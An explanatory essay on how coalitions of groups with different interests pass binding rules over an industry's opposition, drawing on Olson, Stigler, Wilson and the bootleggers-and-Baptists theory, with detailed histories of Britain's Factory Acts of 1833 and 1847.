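# How coalitions of different interests enact binding rules over an industry's opposition

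## How an organised industry resists binding rules, and what a coalition changes

Binding regulation is a legal duty or prohibition with a sanction behind it, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or a prison term. It differs from a voluntary pledge, which a company can drop once keeping it becomes expensive. Companies that face binding rules usually oppose them, and they often manage to kill the bill or thin it out before it passes. Yet legislatures have bound textile mills, drug makers and power stations over their owners' objections. In the 2020s several have tried to do the same to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. (Statutes often pick these companies out by the amount of computation they use in training.)

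Some of the laws that passed had the support of a cross-interest coalition, a set of groups with different goals or material interests that support the same measure, whether or not they work together. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) draws on work by the economist Bruce Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith to describe several degrees of contact between moral campaigners and a business that wants the same rule. The business may make the moral argument itself, the two sides may push for the rule separately, the business may support the campaigners, or a government may bring everyone together. Partners in a working alliance can trade concessions and promise each other votes, but supporters who never meet can't make such deals, so an opponent can win one of them over with an amendment that the other never hears about.

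To pass a law, supporters need an enacting coalition, a group that is large enough and agrees enough on the text. Opponents have an easier job because a blocking coalition has to be able to stop the law, but its members don't have to agree on an alternative.

### Why a few firms tend to beat many beneficiaries

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Scholars of politics had long assumed that they would. If a law cleans the air, everyone breathes the cleaner air, including those who did nothing to pass the law, and one person's contribution is too small to decide the outcome. A self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, and if everyone does this, the work does not get done. Small groups can avoid this problem because each member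 gets a larger share of the benefit. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson explained that a member who acts alone for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if the group has ten identical members, but only a millionth if it has a million.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a bill would cost five firms $1 billion each and would give 100 million people $100 each. The public gains $10 billion, the firms lose $5 billion, and society as a whole comes out $5 billion ahead. This is the pattern of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits: a law's costs fall heavily on a few firms while its benefits spread thinly over many people. Suppose also that a serious lobbying campaign costs $50 million and moves the bill's chance of passing by 40 percentage points, up or down, with each dollar buying an equal slice of the effect. Someone with a personal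 stake of *v* dollars then gets back, for every dollar spent,

0.4 × *v* ÷ 50,000,000.

A firm would get back $8 for each dollar it spent on the campaign, so any one of the five would pay for the whole campaign by itself. A member of the public would get back $0.0000008, less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The public as a whole would get back $80 for each dollar, and fifty cents a person would cover the campaign's cost, but nobody can collect the fifty cents. A campaign pays for itself only for someone with at least $125 million at stake, and no member of the public has close to that much at stake. If the bill started with an even chance of passing, the firms' campaign would cut that to one in ten.

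Now suppose a manufacturer expects a $300 million profit from safety equipment that the bill would require the five firms to buy. Each dollar it spends on lobbying returns $2.40, so it pays for a campaign. If the two campaigns cancel out, the bill again has an even chance of passing, although the public has still contributed nothing. But the five firms have $5 billion at stake between them and can outspend the manufacturer. The manufacturer would also have no reason to keep supporting the bill if the drafters removed the clause that requires the equipment.

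Actual lobbying looks much as this arithmetic would suggest. Olson cited an index of 1,247 organisations that filed reports under the American lobbying law in the late 1940s, of which 825 represented business. He also cited figures showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a Princeton teaching text, reports that in 2006 corporations, trade associations and professional bodies made up about 52 per cent of the organised interests in a directory of Washington lobbyists, and unions about 1 per cent. The chapter also gives an example of an organised group prevailing over majority opinion. Polls found that some 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, but Congress several times voted down the idea, which the National Rifle Association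 opposed.

Olson argues that some large groups, such as unions and farm bodies, manage to organise by offering members something outsiders cannot have, such as a job in a unionised workplace, a professional journal or technical advice. He called this a selective incentive, and saw the group's political power as a by-product. His most telling example is the American Farm Bureau, whose members got first call on the county agent, an adviser whose salary came partly from the federal government. The Bureau had 466,000 members in 1921 but only 163,000 by 1933, even though it had won laws that farmers liked in the meantime. Olson attributes the fall to an agreement that restricted what the agents could do for the Bureau and its members. Farmers then had less reason to pay dues, because they could benefit from the laws without joining. Such a body can be a valuable coalition partner because its other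 activities have already funded its organisation.

### What industries want from the state

Olson's argument explains why firms lobby. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked what they lobby for. He listed four benefits an industry may seek from the state's power to coerce: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Political parties need votes and resources, and an organised industry can supply both. Each consumer loses only a little, so few find it worthwhile to learn why. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry's interests. He regarded rules that really hurt an industry as exceptions, though he thought the same theory could explain them.

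The laws in the chapters that follow are mostly such exceptions, and one of Stigler's own studies suggests how they arise. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted loose limits. Stigler compared the states and found that limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but to 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

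So one industry may win a rule that binds another. Economists speak of raising rivals' costs when a firm supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. The same motive can divide an industry. The economist Howard Marvel has interpreted Britain's Factory Act of 1833 as a law that some mill owners welcomed because it fell harder on others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two modern examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither example shows that the large firms had asked for the rule, since a company can fight a law, lose, and still suffer less from it than its smaller competitors.

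Stigler's general claim is stronger than his evidence. A generally admiring essay that ProMarket published for the article's fiftieth anniversary describes his sentence about acquired regulation as an overclaim. In his other main test, he examined when states first licensed various occupations, and he called the results "not robust" because more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. But he expected customers who could organise to "weaken, delay, or prevent" licensing, and states with a lot of livestock, where veterinarians faced a well-defined body of customers, did license veterinarians later. An industry can likewise try to weaken, delay or prevent a binding rule that it faces.

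The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture by industry was the normal case. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the idea. From their findings he developed a classification by how a policy spreads its costs and benefits:

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
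| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| **Many get the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

Stigler's acquired regulation, such as a tax loophole that enriches one industry at everyone else's expense, belongs under client politics. A safety rule for a concentrated industry belongs under entrepreneurial politics. The entrepreneur is the person who has to act for an unorganised public, perhaps a legislator who chairs a committee or a campaigner exposing a scandal. Wilson's types help to sort cases, but *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns against treating them as a robust predictive theory.

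*Assessing the Lay of the Land* raises a more specific objection, that the people who write a bill decide much of the distribution of its costs and benefits as they write. The chapter therefore sorts policies by which side is effectively organised. This version is better for studying coalitions. In the example, a clause in the bill brings the equipment maker into the campaign. The bill then changes from a case of entrepreneurial politics, with organised opponents facing unorganised supporters, to a contest between interest groups.

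### Counting votes

Money gets a group access to legislators, but a bill still needs a majority to pass. Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Reformers hold 40 seats and the industry's allies hold 35. The other 25 members represent farming districts, have no strong view, and hear about the bill only from the industry. A farmers' union that buys from the five firms and wants safer products then offers to campaign in those districts if the bill exempts small farms.

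| Version of the bill | Reform bloc (40) | Farm bloc (25) | Industry bloc (35) | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Fails |
| Exempts small farms | 37 | 15 | 0 | 52 | Passes |
| Exempts small farms and starts five years later | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | Fails |

The exemption loses the votes of three strict reformers and gains those of fifteen farm members. Adding a long delay wins five more farm members, but ten reformers now think the bill too weak to deserve a vote. Although those ten want a stronger law, they join the industry bloc, which wants none, and the last five farm members in voting the bill down. An industry can sometimes defeat a rule without arguing against it, by offering amendments until the rule's own supporters give up. If the legislature required 60 votes, as the United States Senate does in practice for most bills, the version with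 only the exemption would fail as well.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach economics to regulators who did not know any. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them knew it quite well, and that some companies under costly rules were afraid he would succeed in getting the rules removed. His explanation was that one group may back a rule on moral grounds while another backs it because it profits. He named this pairing after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

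Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) stated the theory more boldly. It holds that durable social regulation appears when both kinds of group demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign money can produce it alone. The theory predicts that beside the campaigners who speak in public there should be a quieter group that expects to profit from the rule and spends some of the money on politicians. It also predicts the form of the rule, because the bootlegger's profit depends on the details. A ban on Sunday sales helps him, but a ban on Sunday drinking would ruin him. Similarly, an established manufacturer should prefer a rule that prescribes a technology it already owns, with stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, to a pollution tax or a target that competitors may meet in the cheapest way. Regulators have their own reasons to accept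 such a rule, because a simple, uniform rule leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and costs less to enforce.

Yandle's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. The rule removed the advantage of western mines that sold cleaner coal, and it pleased both eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups. Dudley, who worked on hazardous waste rules in the 1980s, describes a similar case involving the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, a lobby of waste-treatment companies. Like environmentalists, the Council wanted an absolute ban on land disposal rather than a standard based on risk, which would have let some waste go into the ground untreated. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually issued such a ban, which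 sent the waste to the Council's members.

Both stories fit the theory well, though both come from writers who admire it. Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere" once one has learned the pattern. That is as much a reason for doubt as for confidence, because almost any rule makes money for somebody. His account of the northern spotted owl shows the difficulty. Restrictions on logging in federal forests pushed up the price of timber, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. The profits show that the company gained, but calling it a bootlegger in the sense that matters would require evidence that it worked for the restrictions and some reason to think that they would have failed without it. The same test applies to AI, to which Yandle has since extended his theory.

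### How diffuse interests win

The 1983 theory has a large gap because it leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull gives the public a larger part. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that weak interests such as consumers win far more often than Olson's logic allows, citing cases that include European farm policy and US drug policy. In his view, the main problem is legitimacy. Legislators suspect an industry's motives, so the industry has to connect its demands to a public purpose, and groups that speak for the public can supply or refuse that connection. Policies succeed when activists, regulators and sometimes firms form what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions, which share an account of the public interest.

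Trumbull and Olson disagree less than it seems, because Olson explained who will pay for a lobby and Trumbull explained whose claims legislators will believe. It is hard to dispute Olson's observation that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. But a few activists can speak for millions of people who never paid any dues, provided that legislators take them seriously. A funded partner is very useful during committee drafting, because activists cannot easily put in as many hours as an industry can over two years.

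Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), emphasised how much attention the public pays to an issue. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The public rarely cared about them, and organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted because they lobbied skilfully and legislators were willing to defer to their expertise. Once voters start to care about an issue, politicians have a reason to stop deferring, and the managers' advantage shrinks. Olson had made a similar observation in 1965, writing that a single industry is strong on matters that concern only itself but weaker on questions that divide the whole nation, where it faces organised labour and other large groups.

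A focusing event (a disaster or scandal that draws public attention to a problem and puts it before legislators) can move an issue out of quiet politics within days. In the invented legislature, such an event would put direct pressure on the farm bloc, because its members would start to fear their own voters. But attention fades, often before anyone has settled the rule's definitions, exemptions and starting date. Culpepper's evidence comes from corporate law, so applying it to safety rules requires a further inference, though a plausible one.

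### What a partner supplies, and what it charges

Most obviously, a partner can bring votes, especially from districts that the reformers could not reach. Partners can also lend each other legitimacy. Campaigners give a business a respectable reason for what it wants, and a business that says it can live with a rule makes it harder for others to call the rule unworkable. Dudley recalls that the press cited the waste-treatment companies as "the good industry". A partner may also bring money or information, and information is sometimes scarcer. Dudley quotes a Senate staffer as saying that the aides who did the most to write the 1984 hazardous waste law got most of their information from environmental lobbies and the Council.

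The remaining contribution comes after the law has passed, when the industry still opposes it but the public has stopped paying attention. A partner with a continuing stake can watch enforcement, go to court and resist repeal. When the agency refused to list used oil as hazardous waste, the Council joined an environmental group in a lawsuit, and the court sent the decision back to the agency. Even firms that opposed the rules can come to defend them. Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* observes that the firms which fought environmental controls hardest in the 1960s later opposed reforming them, because they had already paid to comply and the controls now held back new competitors.

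In return for its support, a coalition partner usually wants concessions in the text of the law. It may ask for a carve-out (an exemption written into a law, often to win or keep a supporter), a later starting date, or a narrower rule that covers fewer firms or activities. Such concessions can be exact. Stigler reports that in 1959 the smallest refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, and he attributes the difference to the political strength of small firms. In a federal country the partner may ask for preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption leaves stricter state laws in force, but a broader version displaces those too, and reformers can end up with a national law weaker than the state laws it replaced.

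For each of the laws and bills that follow, then, the questions are these:

- Who supported the measure, what did each group want from it, and did the groups bargain with one another or only happen to agree?
- What did each partner contribute, and which words in the text did it get in return?
- How did the industry respond: by open opposition, by amendment and delay, or by dividing among its own members?
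- Is there evidence that the measure would have failed without the partner, or did a disaster, an election or a change of government do most of the work?
- After enactment, who defended the law, and did it still bind anyone once the industry had been to court and back to the legislature?

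## Britain's Factory Act of 1833

The Factory Act of 1833 limited the working hours of children and teenagers in most British textile mills and provided for four government inspectors to enforce the limits. Parliament had passed factory laws since 1802, but none had paid anyone to check that mill owners obeyed. The Act followed three years of campaigning by an alliance of Tory churchmen, radical workers and a few manufacturers. It was not the law the alliance had asked for, and some economists think it gave certain mill owners the law they wanted.

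### Laws without enforcers

Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the father of the later prime minister, introduced the first of these laws in 1802. According to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), he turned to Parliament because he knew his own factories were badly run and had no time to fix them. His act, which met almost no opposition, limited parish apprentices, the poor children whom local officials bound to an employer, to twelve hours of work a day. Magistrates had to choose two visitors from among themselves to inspect the mills, and could fine offenders between £2 and £5. Some did their duty, but in some districts nobody seems to have heard of the act. It was soon outdated because, as steam engines spread, owners built mills in towns, where they could hire children from local families instead of housing apprentices, and the magistrates had no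 power over those children's hours.

Robert Owen, who had shortened the working day at his own mills in Scotland, drafted a wider law in 1815. It would have covered all large textile mills, barred children under ten, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day, and provided for paid inspectors. Peel took up the bill but agreed to a committee of inquiry, which gave opponents time to organise. The act that passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, and allowed twelve hours' work for those under sixteen. It had no inspectors, so enforcement fell to the magistrates again. *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* (2011) reports only two convictions while the act was in force.

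Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so any complaint had to come from someone who worked there. An informer could collect half the fine, which might be £5 or £10, but he would probably lose his job, and no other mill in the district would hire him. Many workers also gained from breaking the law. Adult spinners often hired their own piecers, the children who joined broken threads, and turned out more yarn if the piecers stayed late. According to figures cited by Hutchins and Harrison, workers rather than owners employed about half of the people under eighteen in seventy Lancashire mills. A spinner with three piecers might send them out one at a time, so that each child worked only the legal hours while the machine ran at least an hour longer.

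Parliament amended the law in 1825 and 1831. It barred mill owners and their close relatives from judging factory cases, but cut the time for making a complaint from three months to three weeks. John Cam Hobhouse's 1831 act extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen. Hobhouse had wanted to include woollen mills, but Scottish members and woollen manufacturers in the West of England defeated the proposal. The manufacturers argued that mills on rivers could not keep regular hours.

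### The ten-hours alliance

In September 1830 Richard Oastler, the steward of an estate near Huddersfield, stayed with John Wood, a major Yorkshire manufacturer who had quietly been trying to improve factory conditions. Wood told him how children in the mills lived. Oastler, who campaigned against slavery in the West Indies, then wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* about what he called "Yorkshire Slavery". No law then limited hours in the woollen and worsted mills, and children in Bradford worked thirteen hours with a single half-hour break. Nobody contradicted Oastler's facts. One hostile correspondent accepted his figures on hours but thought the children were better off in a mill than rambling about until they were twelve or fourteen.

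Oastler was a Tory who did not believe in votes for all men. Radical workers from Huddersfield, who wanted those votes, nevertheless came to see him at his home, Fixby Hall. According to The Victorian Web, the two sides agreed to work together on factory hours despite their political differences, and they never dissolved the agreement.

The coalition's members had different reasons for joining. Tories like Oastler disliked the new manufacturers and wanted to restore an older society in which landowners and clergy took responsibility for the poor. Evangelicals such as Lord Ashley and the Reverend George Bull worried about the children's religion and morals. Doctors warned that long hours stunted growth and bent limbs. The mill owner John Fielden had started work in his father's mill at ten and remembered how ten hours a day had worn him out. A humane employer could do little by himself, since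 competitors who kept longer hours could sell more cheaply.

Local groups called Short-Time Committees ran the campaign in the mill towns. The Peel Web's *The Factory Question* describes their members as radical and Tory workers and tradesmen, and their funders as clergymen, squires and some industrialists. Oastler paid so much into the central funds that he bankrupted himself and went to prison for debt. These funders met many of the costs for moral or political reasons, which solved much of the problem that Olson described.

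Most workers wanted a shorter day for themselves. A spinner could not work without piecers, and one engine drove the whole mill, so if everyone under eighteen had to leave after ten hours, the adults would have to stop too. A bill that openly limited men's hours would have met resistance in Parliament, where many believed that adults should be free to make their own contracts. The *Manchester and Salford Advertiser* said frankly in 1832 that this was why reformers asked only for limits on children. A meeting at Leeds gave another reason, that such limits would create jobs for unemployed men.

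Edward Tufnell, who later collected evidence for the government, claimed that none of the witnesses who told him they wanted a ten-hour law supported it out of humanity. His sample was poor because the Short-Time Committees had decided to boycott the inquiry. Workers could also want a shorter day for themselves and still pity their children. But the speeches and resolutions that Hutchins and Harrison collected leave little doubt that the workers mainly wanted shorter hours for adults.

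Workers in Lancashire, who had lived for years under cotton laws that nobody enforced, asked Parliament to ban mills from running their engines outside fixed hours, because an engine is much easier to check than the hours of several hundred children. Yorkshire workers had no experience of factory laws and were less demanding about enforcement. They supported a bill that relied solely on a book in which the employer recorded the hours. In April 1832 more than 12,000 people attended a meeting at York in support of the bill, many after walking through a day and night of rain.

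### The quarrel over evidence

Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, sponsored the bill, which would have limited everyone under eighteen to ten hours of work a day and eight on Saturdays. Manufacturers opposed it, and the Commons sent it to a select committee chaired by Sadler. The committee spent the 1832 session hearing about exhaustion, deformity and beatings. By the time its report came out in January 1833, Sadler had lost an election at Leeds to the historian Thomas Macaulay, who opposed limits on adult labour. Lord Ashley took over the bill at Bull's request.

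The mill owners now attacked the evidence. In April their spokesman, Wilson Patten, asked for a royal commission to visit the factory districts. He had some good points, as Hansard's record of the debate, *Factories Commission*, shows. Sadler's side had called all of the committee's roughly eighty witnesses. Fifty-one came from in and around Leeds, and none from the mills of the West of England. Fifteen of the twenty-one medical witnesses practised in London and knew little about factories. Patten also offered to prove that a witness who had blamed his crooked body on mill work had hurt himself wrestling.

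Ashley replied that Parliament had been studying the question for decades and that the owners had already been given a chance to present evidence. In 1818 they had sent their own doctors around the mills, and one admitted examining 1,170 people in nine hours, less than half a minute each. Fielden predicted that owners would clean up their mills before the commissioners arrived. The Commons voted for the commission by 74 to 73.

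The reformers took the vote as a defeat, but it also committed their opponents to some form of legislation. Patten had said that everyone agreed on shortening children's hours, and to win votes he had changed his motion so that Parliament could legislate that session. Right after the vote, Ashley observed that some factory bill was now bound to pass.

Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire met the commissioners with protests and refused to testify. The civil servant Edwin Chadwick oversaw the report, which appeared within about two months and surprised both sides. It found that children commonly worked as long as adults, that many suffered physically and got little or no schooling, and that they were not free agents. It called the existing law "almost entirely inoperative" and recommended new legislation. In July, The Spectator complained that in some important respects the report contradicted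 the findings of the commissioners on the spot.

Chadwick's report also recommended government inspectors, an idea that came partly from manufacturers. According to Hutchins and Harrison, it was pressed on the commission mainly by owners who wanted other mills held to the hours they kept themselves. These owners asked for officials who would live in each district and have sole power to judge complaints. The commissioners thought that too expensive and proposed travelling inspectors instead. Ashley's side wanted to enforce the law through larger fines, larger rewards for informers, and prison for a third offence. But larger rewards would have done little to persuade a worker to complain if he expected to lose his livelihood for it.

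### How the government divided the coalition

Lord Althorp, who led the Whig government in the Commons, let Ashley's bill pass its second reading in June without a vote. On 18 July he moved an amendment that changed only the age in Ashley's clause, so that it would protect people under thirteen instead of under eighteen. He promised to follow this with a limit of eight hours instead of ten.

According to Hansard, Althorp openly explained that a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen would prevent mills from running more than ten hours a day. Foreign competitors had no such limit, and he feared that mills would close and leave crowded towns without bread. His own plan would let mills run as long as Hobhouse's act already allowed, because an owner could employ two sets of children in turn alongside the same adults. When Althorp asked Ashley whether he meant to limit adult labour, Ashley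 said that this was not his direct object but that he would "heartily rejoice" if it happened.

The table sets Ashley's bill beside the act that Parliament eventually passed.

| | Ashley's bill | Act of 1833 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | No work | No work, except in silk mills |
| 9 to 12 | 10 hours a day | 48 hours a week and at most 9 in a day, phased in by age; 10 hours a day in silk mills |
| 13 to 17 | 10 hours a day | 12 hours a day and 69 a week, with no night work |
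| Adults | No direct limit, but mills would have to close after 10 hours | No limit |
| Enforcement | Sworn records, rising fines, prison for a third offence | Four inspectors, fines of £1 to £20 |

The government offered the youngest children more protection than the reformers had asked for, which made it easy for members who cared about small children to vote against Ashley. Joseph Pease, for example, said he would support Althorp because no child ought to work ten hours a day. The amendment also appealed to owners who thought ten hours too short a working day for a mill. Sir George Phillips read out resolutions in which master cotton manufacturers approved the ministers' plan and called Ashley's bill ruinous.

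Robert Torrens, an economist who supported Ashley, argued in the second half of the debate, printed in Hansard's *Factories Regulations*, that relays of children would let mills keep adults at work for fourteen or sixteen hours. He added that families would lose more of their young children's wages under an eight-hour limit than under a ten-hour one, and would have to make up the difference by working their older children harder. George Wood, a member who supported the ministers, had already argued that mills would have to close once teenagers reached their twelve-hour limit. Who was right depended on whether an owner could run his machines without teenagers. The radical William Cobbett said sarcastically that he had learned England's greatness depended on 300,000 little girls and would vanish if they worked two hours less a day.

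Ashley lost by 238 votes to 93. The minority was still politically mixed, like the alliance outside Parliament. It included Cobbett and Fielden, the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell, and Sir Henry Hardinge, a former Tory minister. Ashley then handed the bill to Althorp. The next day, the newspaper Albion and the Star said that the House had sacrificed the children to the "Moloch" of the manufacturers.

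A later vote shows how far the workers' aims had diverged from the children's. Joseph Brotherton, one of the ten-hours party, moved to raise the limit for children under thirteen from eight hours to ten, saying that this would be better for both masters and workers. Hansard's *Factories Regulation* lists Cobbett, Fielden and Torrens among the sixteen members who voted for the motion; forty voted against it. The supporters may have been thinking of family incomes, which one speaker expected to fall from ten shillings a week to four. But only a common limit of ten hours could also stop the adults' work for the day, and these men preferred it to a stricter limit for children alone.

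Industries won concessions while the bill was in committee. Hansard records that the Commons voted 40 to 29 to exempt lace factories, after hearing that the bill would reach only a fifth of the trade and that few young people worked in it. Members also voted 60 to 20 to keep a clause that let mills make up time lost through accidents, which Brotherton thought would allow evasion. They agreed to phase in the eight-hour limit, first for children under eleven, then for those under twelve, and finally for those under thirteen. *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* attributes the special treatment of silk to vigorous lobbying by silk manufacturers, who said they could not survive without very young workers.

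The inspectors nonetheless had considerable powers. They could enter any mill while it was working, question the children, call witnesses and make rules that bound employers. They could also enforce school attendance and try offenders themselves with the authority of a magistrate. Few reformers were satisfied. More than 100,000 people had gathered near Bradford on 1 July to protest against any weakening of the ten-hours bill, and Bull said the new officials would be factory inquisitors who lacked only a torture room. Many workers assumed that a government friendly to mill owners would appoint the owners' friends as inspectors.

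### Who stood to gain

Parliament was very worried about foreign competition, yet it passed the first factory law with real means of enforcement. Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) offers an explanation that fits Yandle's later theory of bootleggers and Baptists, with large mill owners as the bootleggers. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* summarises the argument. The biggest mills mostly ran on steam. Smaller mills more often ran on water and depended more on children. They lost working time whenever their river was too low or in flood, and made it up with very long hours afterwards. A limit on children's hours would therefore raise their costs more than those of the steam mills and force them to produce less, which should have raised the prices steam mills received. The Reform Act of 1832 had just given manufacturers more seats in Parliament, and in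 Marvel's view the Factory Act passed because of this new political power.

Marvel's evidence includes enforcement records showing that penalties fell disproportionately on smaller mills. This pattern is equally consistent with large owners having designed the law against small mills and with small mills having broken it more often. Marvel was not certain which explanation was right.

Hutchins and Harrison, who wrote more than sixty years before him and had no such theory to defend, provide better support for part of his case. They describe the owners who asked for inspectors, and also a clause in the 1831 act that let magistrates convict an owner whose machines had run at night unless he could prove he had employed nobody under age. Larger manufacturers seem to have asked for this clause, because they were ready to accept a twelve-hour day and did not want smaller neighbours to undercut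 them. In 1832 master spinners in Manchester petitioned for a law that would be "equal and effectual" for everyone. William Bolling, the member for Bolton, whose own firm employed 1,500 people, told the Commons that dishonest masters had profited from the scruples of those who obeyed the law, and he wanted inspectors too.

These owners wanted the law to bind their competitors, but that does not show that they planned to ruin water mills. An employer who already kept to twelve hours had reason to want the same rule for everybody, whatever powered his own mill. Marvel's account also fits badly with the act's concessions for lost time. Mills on rivers had been allowed to make up time lost through water failure since shortly after the 1819 act, and a steam-mill lobby in control of the bill would hardly have wanted to keep such concessions in 1833. Many manufacturers had backed Althorp's plan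 only when the alternative was Ashley's. In March, when Ashley's bill was before the House, the Manchester MP Mark Philips had predicted, according to Hansard, that even one year of it would drive the whole trade abroad.

Marvel also has trouble explaining why Parliament acted when it did. Owners had complained about unfair competition for years without getting an inspector. Some law became unavoidable only after Oastler's campaign, Sadler's witnesses and the meetings in the north. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister who helped to carry the act, called it an evil forced upon the government. The owners' interests do explain much of the law's shape, above all the decision not to regulate the mill's working day.

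In *A Rent-Seeking Explanation of the British Factory Acts* (1984), Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison argue that skilled men stood to gain from the acts. Women and children could do some of the men's work for less money, so limiting their hours would reduce competition for jobs and help keep up men's wages. The Leeds resolution about finding work for unemployed men fits this theory well, and the theory helps explain why workers supported Ashley's bill. But men's gains cannot explain why Parliament preferred Althorp's bill, which became the act of 1833, since organised workers had fought it and most of them had no vote. The act did not shorten the men's own working day, and spinners needed children as assistants, known as piecers, at least as much as they feared them as rivals.

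Clark Nardinelli raised a different doubt in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). He argued that rising incomes and changes in machinery were already reducing the number of children in textile mills. In his account, the act worked as a kind of tax on child labour and sped up that decline. If he is right, both groups had less to gain than the two theories suggest, and owners with modern machinery gave up little by accepting limits on employing young children. But his findings concern the law's effects, and its supporters may have lobbied for gains they expected but did not get.

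The prosecution record is also hard to interpret. Oastler accused magistrates of obstructing convictions, but *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act*, citing research by A. E. Peacock, reports significant evidence that they were willing to convict, a clear change from the 1819 act, which produced two convictions. This willingness is little evidence of how many offences went undetected, because the four inspectors could visit only a limited number of mills and could choose which cases to bring. The act also allowed a fine as low as £1, or none at all, so a conviction might cost an owner less than he had earned by breaking the law. In July 1838 Ashley asked the Commons to declare the law ineffective and lost by only 121 votes to 106. The Spectator reported that Philips blamed greedy parents during the debate for the difficulty of enforcing the law.

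The act's first political test had come in 1836, when the eight-hour limit was about to reach twelve-year-olds and Poulett Thomson introduced a bill to let them work full time. If large owners had valued the limit because it hurt their smaller rivals, they would have had reason to defend it then. In Hutchins and Harrison's account, Oastler, Bull and the Short-Time Committees defended it, though they had denounced the act three years earlier. A petition from Manchester alone carried 33,000 workers' signatures. The government won the second reading by only two votes and withdrew the bill. The campaigners had not given up their original aim, and at some meetings they offered to give up the eight-hour clause in exchange for a ten-hour limit for everyone under twenty-one.

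## Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847

The act of 1833 let teenagers work twelve hours a day and set no limit for women or men. In 1844 Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government introduced a new factory bill. It cut the working day of children under thirteen from eight hours to six and a half, and for the first time put women under the same twelve-hour limit as teenagers. Lord Ashley, who was still leading the ten-hours party in the Commons, moved to lower that limit to ten hours. As with his bill of 1833, almost everyone in the debate expected that men would then have to stop after ten hours too.

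It took three more years and a change of government for the mill owner John Fielden to get a ten-hour law passed. The table gives the main votes, taken from Hansard except for those of 22 March 1844, which are from The Spectator.

| Date | Question before the Commons | For shorter hours | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1844 | Strike out the government's twelve-hour day | 179 | 170 |
| 18 March 1844 | Put a ten-hour day in its place | 161 | 153 |
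| 22 March 1844 | Limit work to twelve hours | 186 | 183 |
| 22 March 1844 | Limit work to ten hours | 181 | 188 |
| 13 May 1844 | Add Ashley's ten-hours clause | 159 | 297 |
| 22 May 1846 | Second reading of the ten-hours bill | 193 | 203 |
| 17 February 1847 | Second reading of Fielden's bill | 195 | 87 |
| 3 March 1847 | Go into committee on the bill | 190 | 100 |
| 21 April 1847 | Accept the bill as it left committee | 104 | 46 |

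### March 1844: a majority against every number

In the first test, Ashley proposed amending a clause in the bill so that the legal working day would end at six in the evening instead of eight. After Ashley won both votes, the home secretary, Sir James Graham, told the House that it had in effect adopted a ten-hours bill.

Ashley's majority crossed party lines. According to the lists in Hansard, Tory country gentlemen and churchmen such as Lord John Manners and Sir Robert Inglis voted with Lord John Russell, Lord Palmerston and other leading Whigs, and with radicals such as Fielden and Thomas Wakley. Russell had opposed a similar bill in 1839 because he thought it cruel to cut wages while food was expensive. He still expected wages to fall, but he now thought that people had too much work and too little food. He argued that if Parliament let in cheap foreign grain, a worker might be better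 off working ten hours for 12 shillings than twelve hours for 16.

The Whigs were in opposition, so they also had a party motive for defeating Peel. Some others voted with Ashley for reasons that had little to do with the workers. George Muntz, the member for Birmingham, disliked the whole bill and said his vote would be the best he had ever given if it encouraged the government to withdraw the bill.

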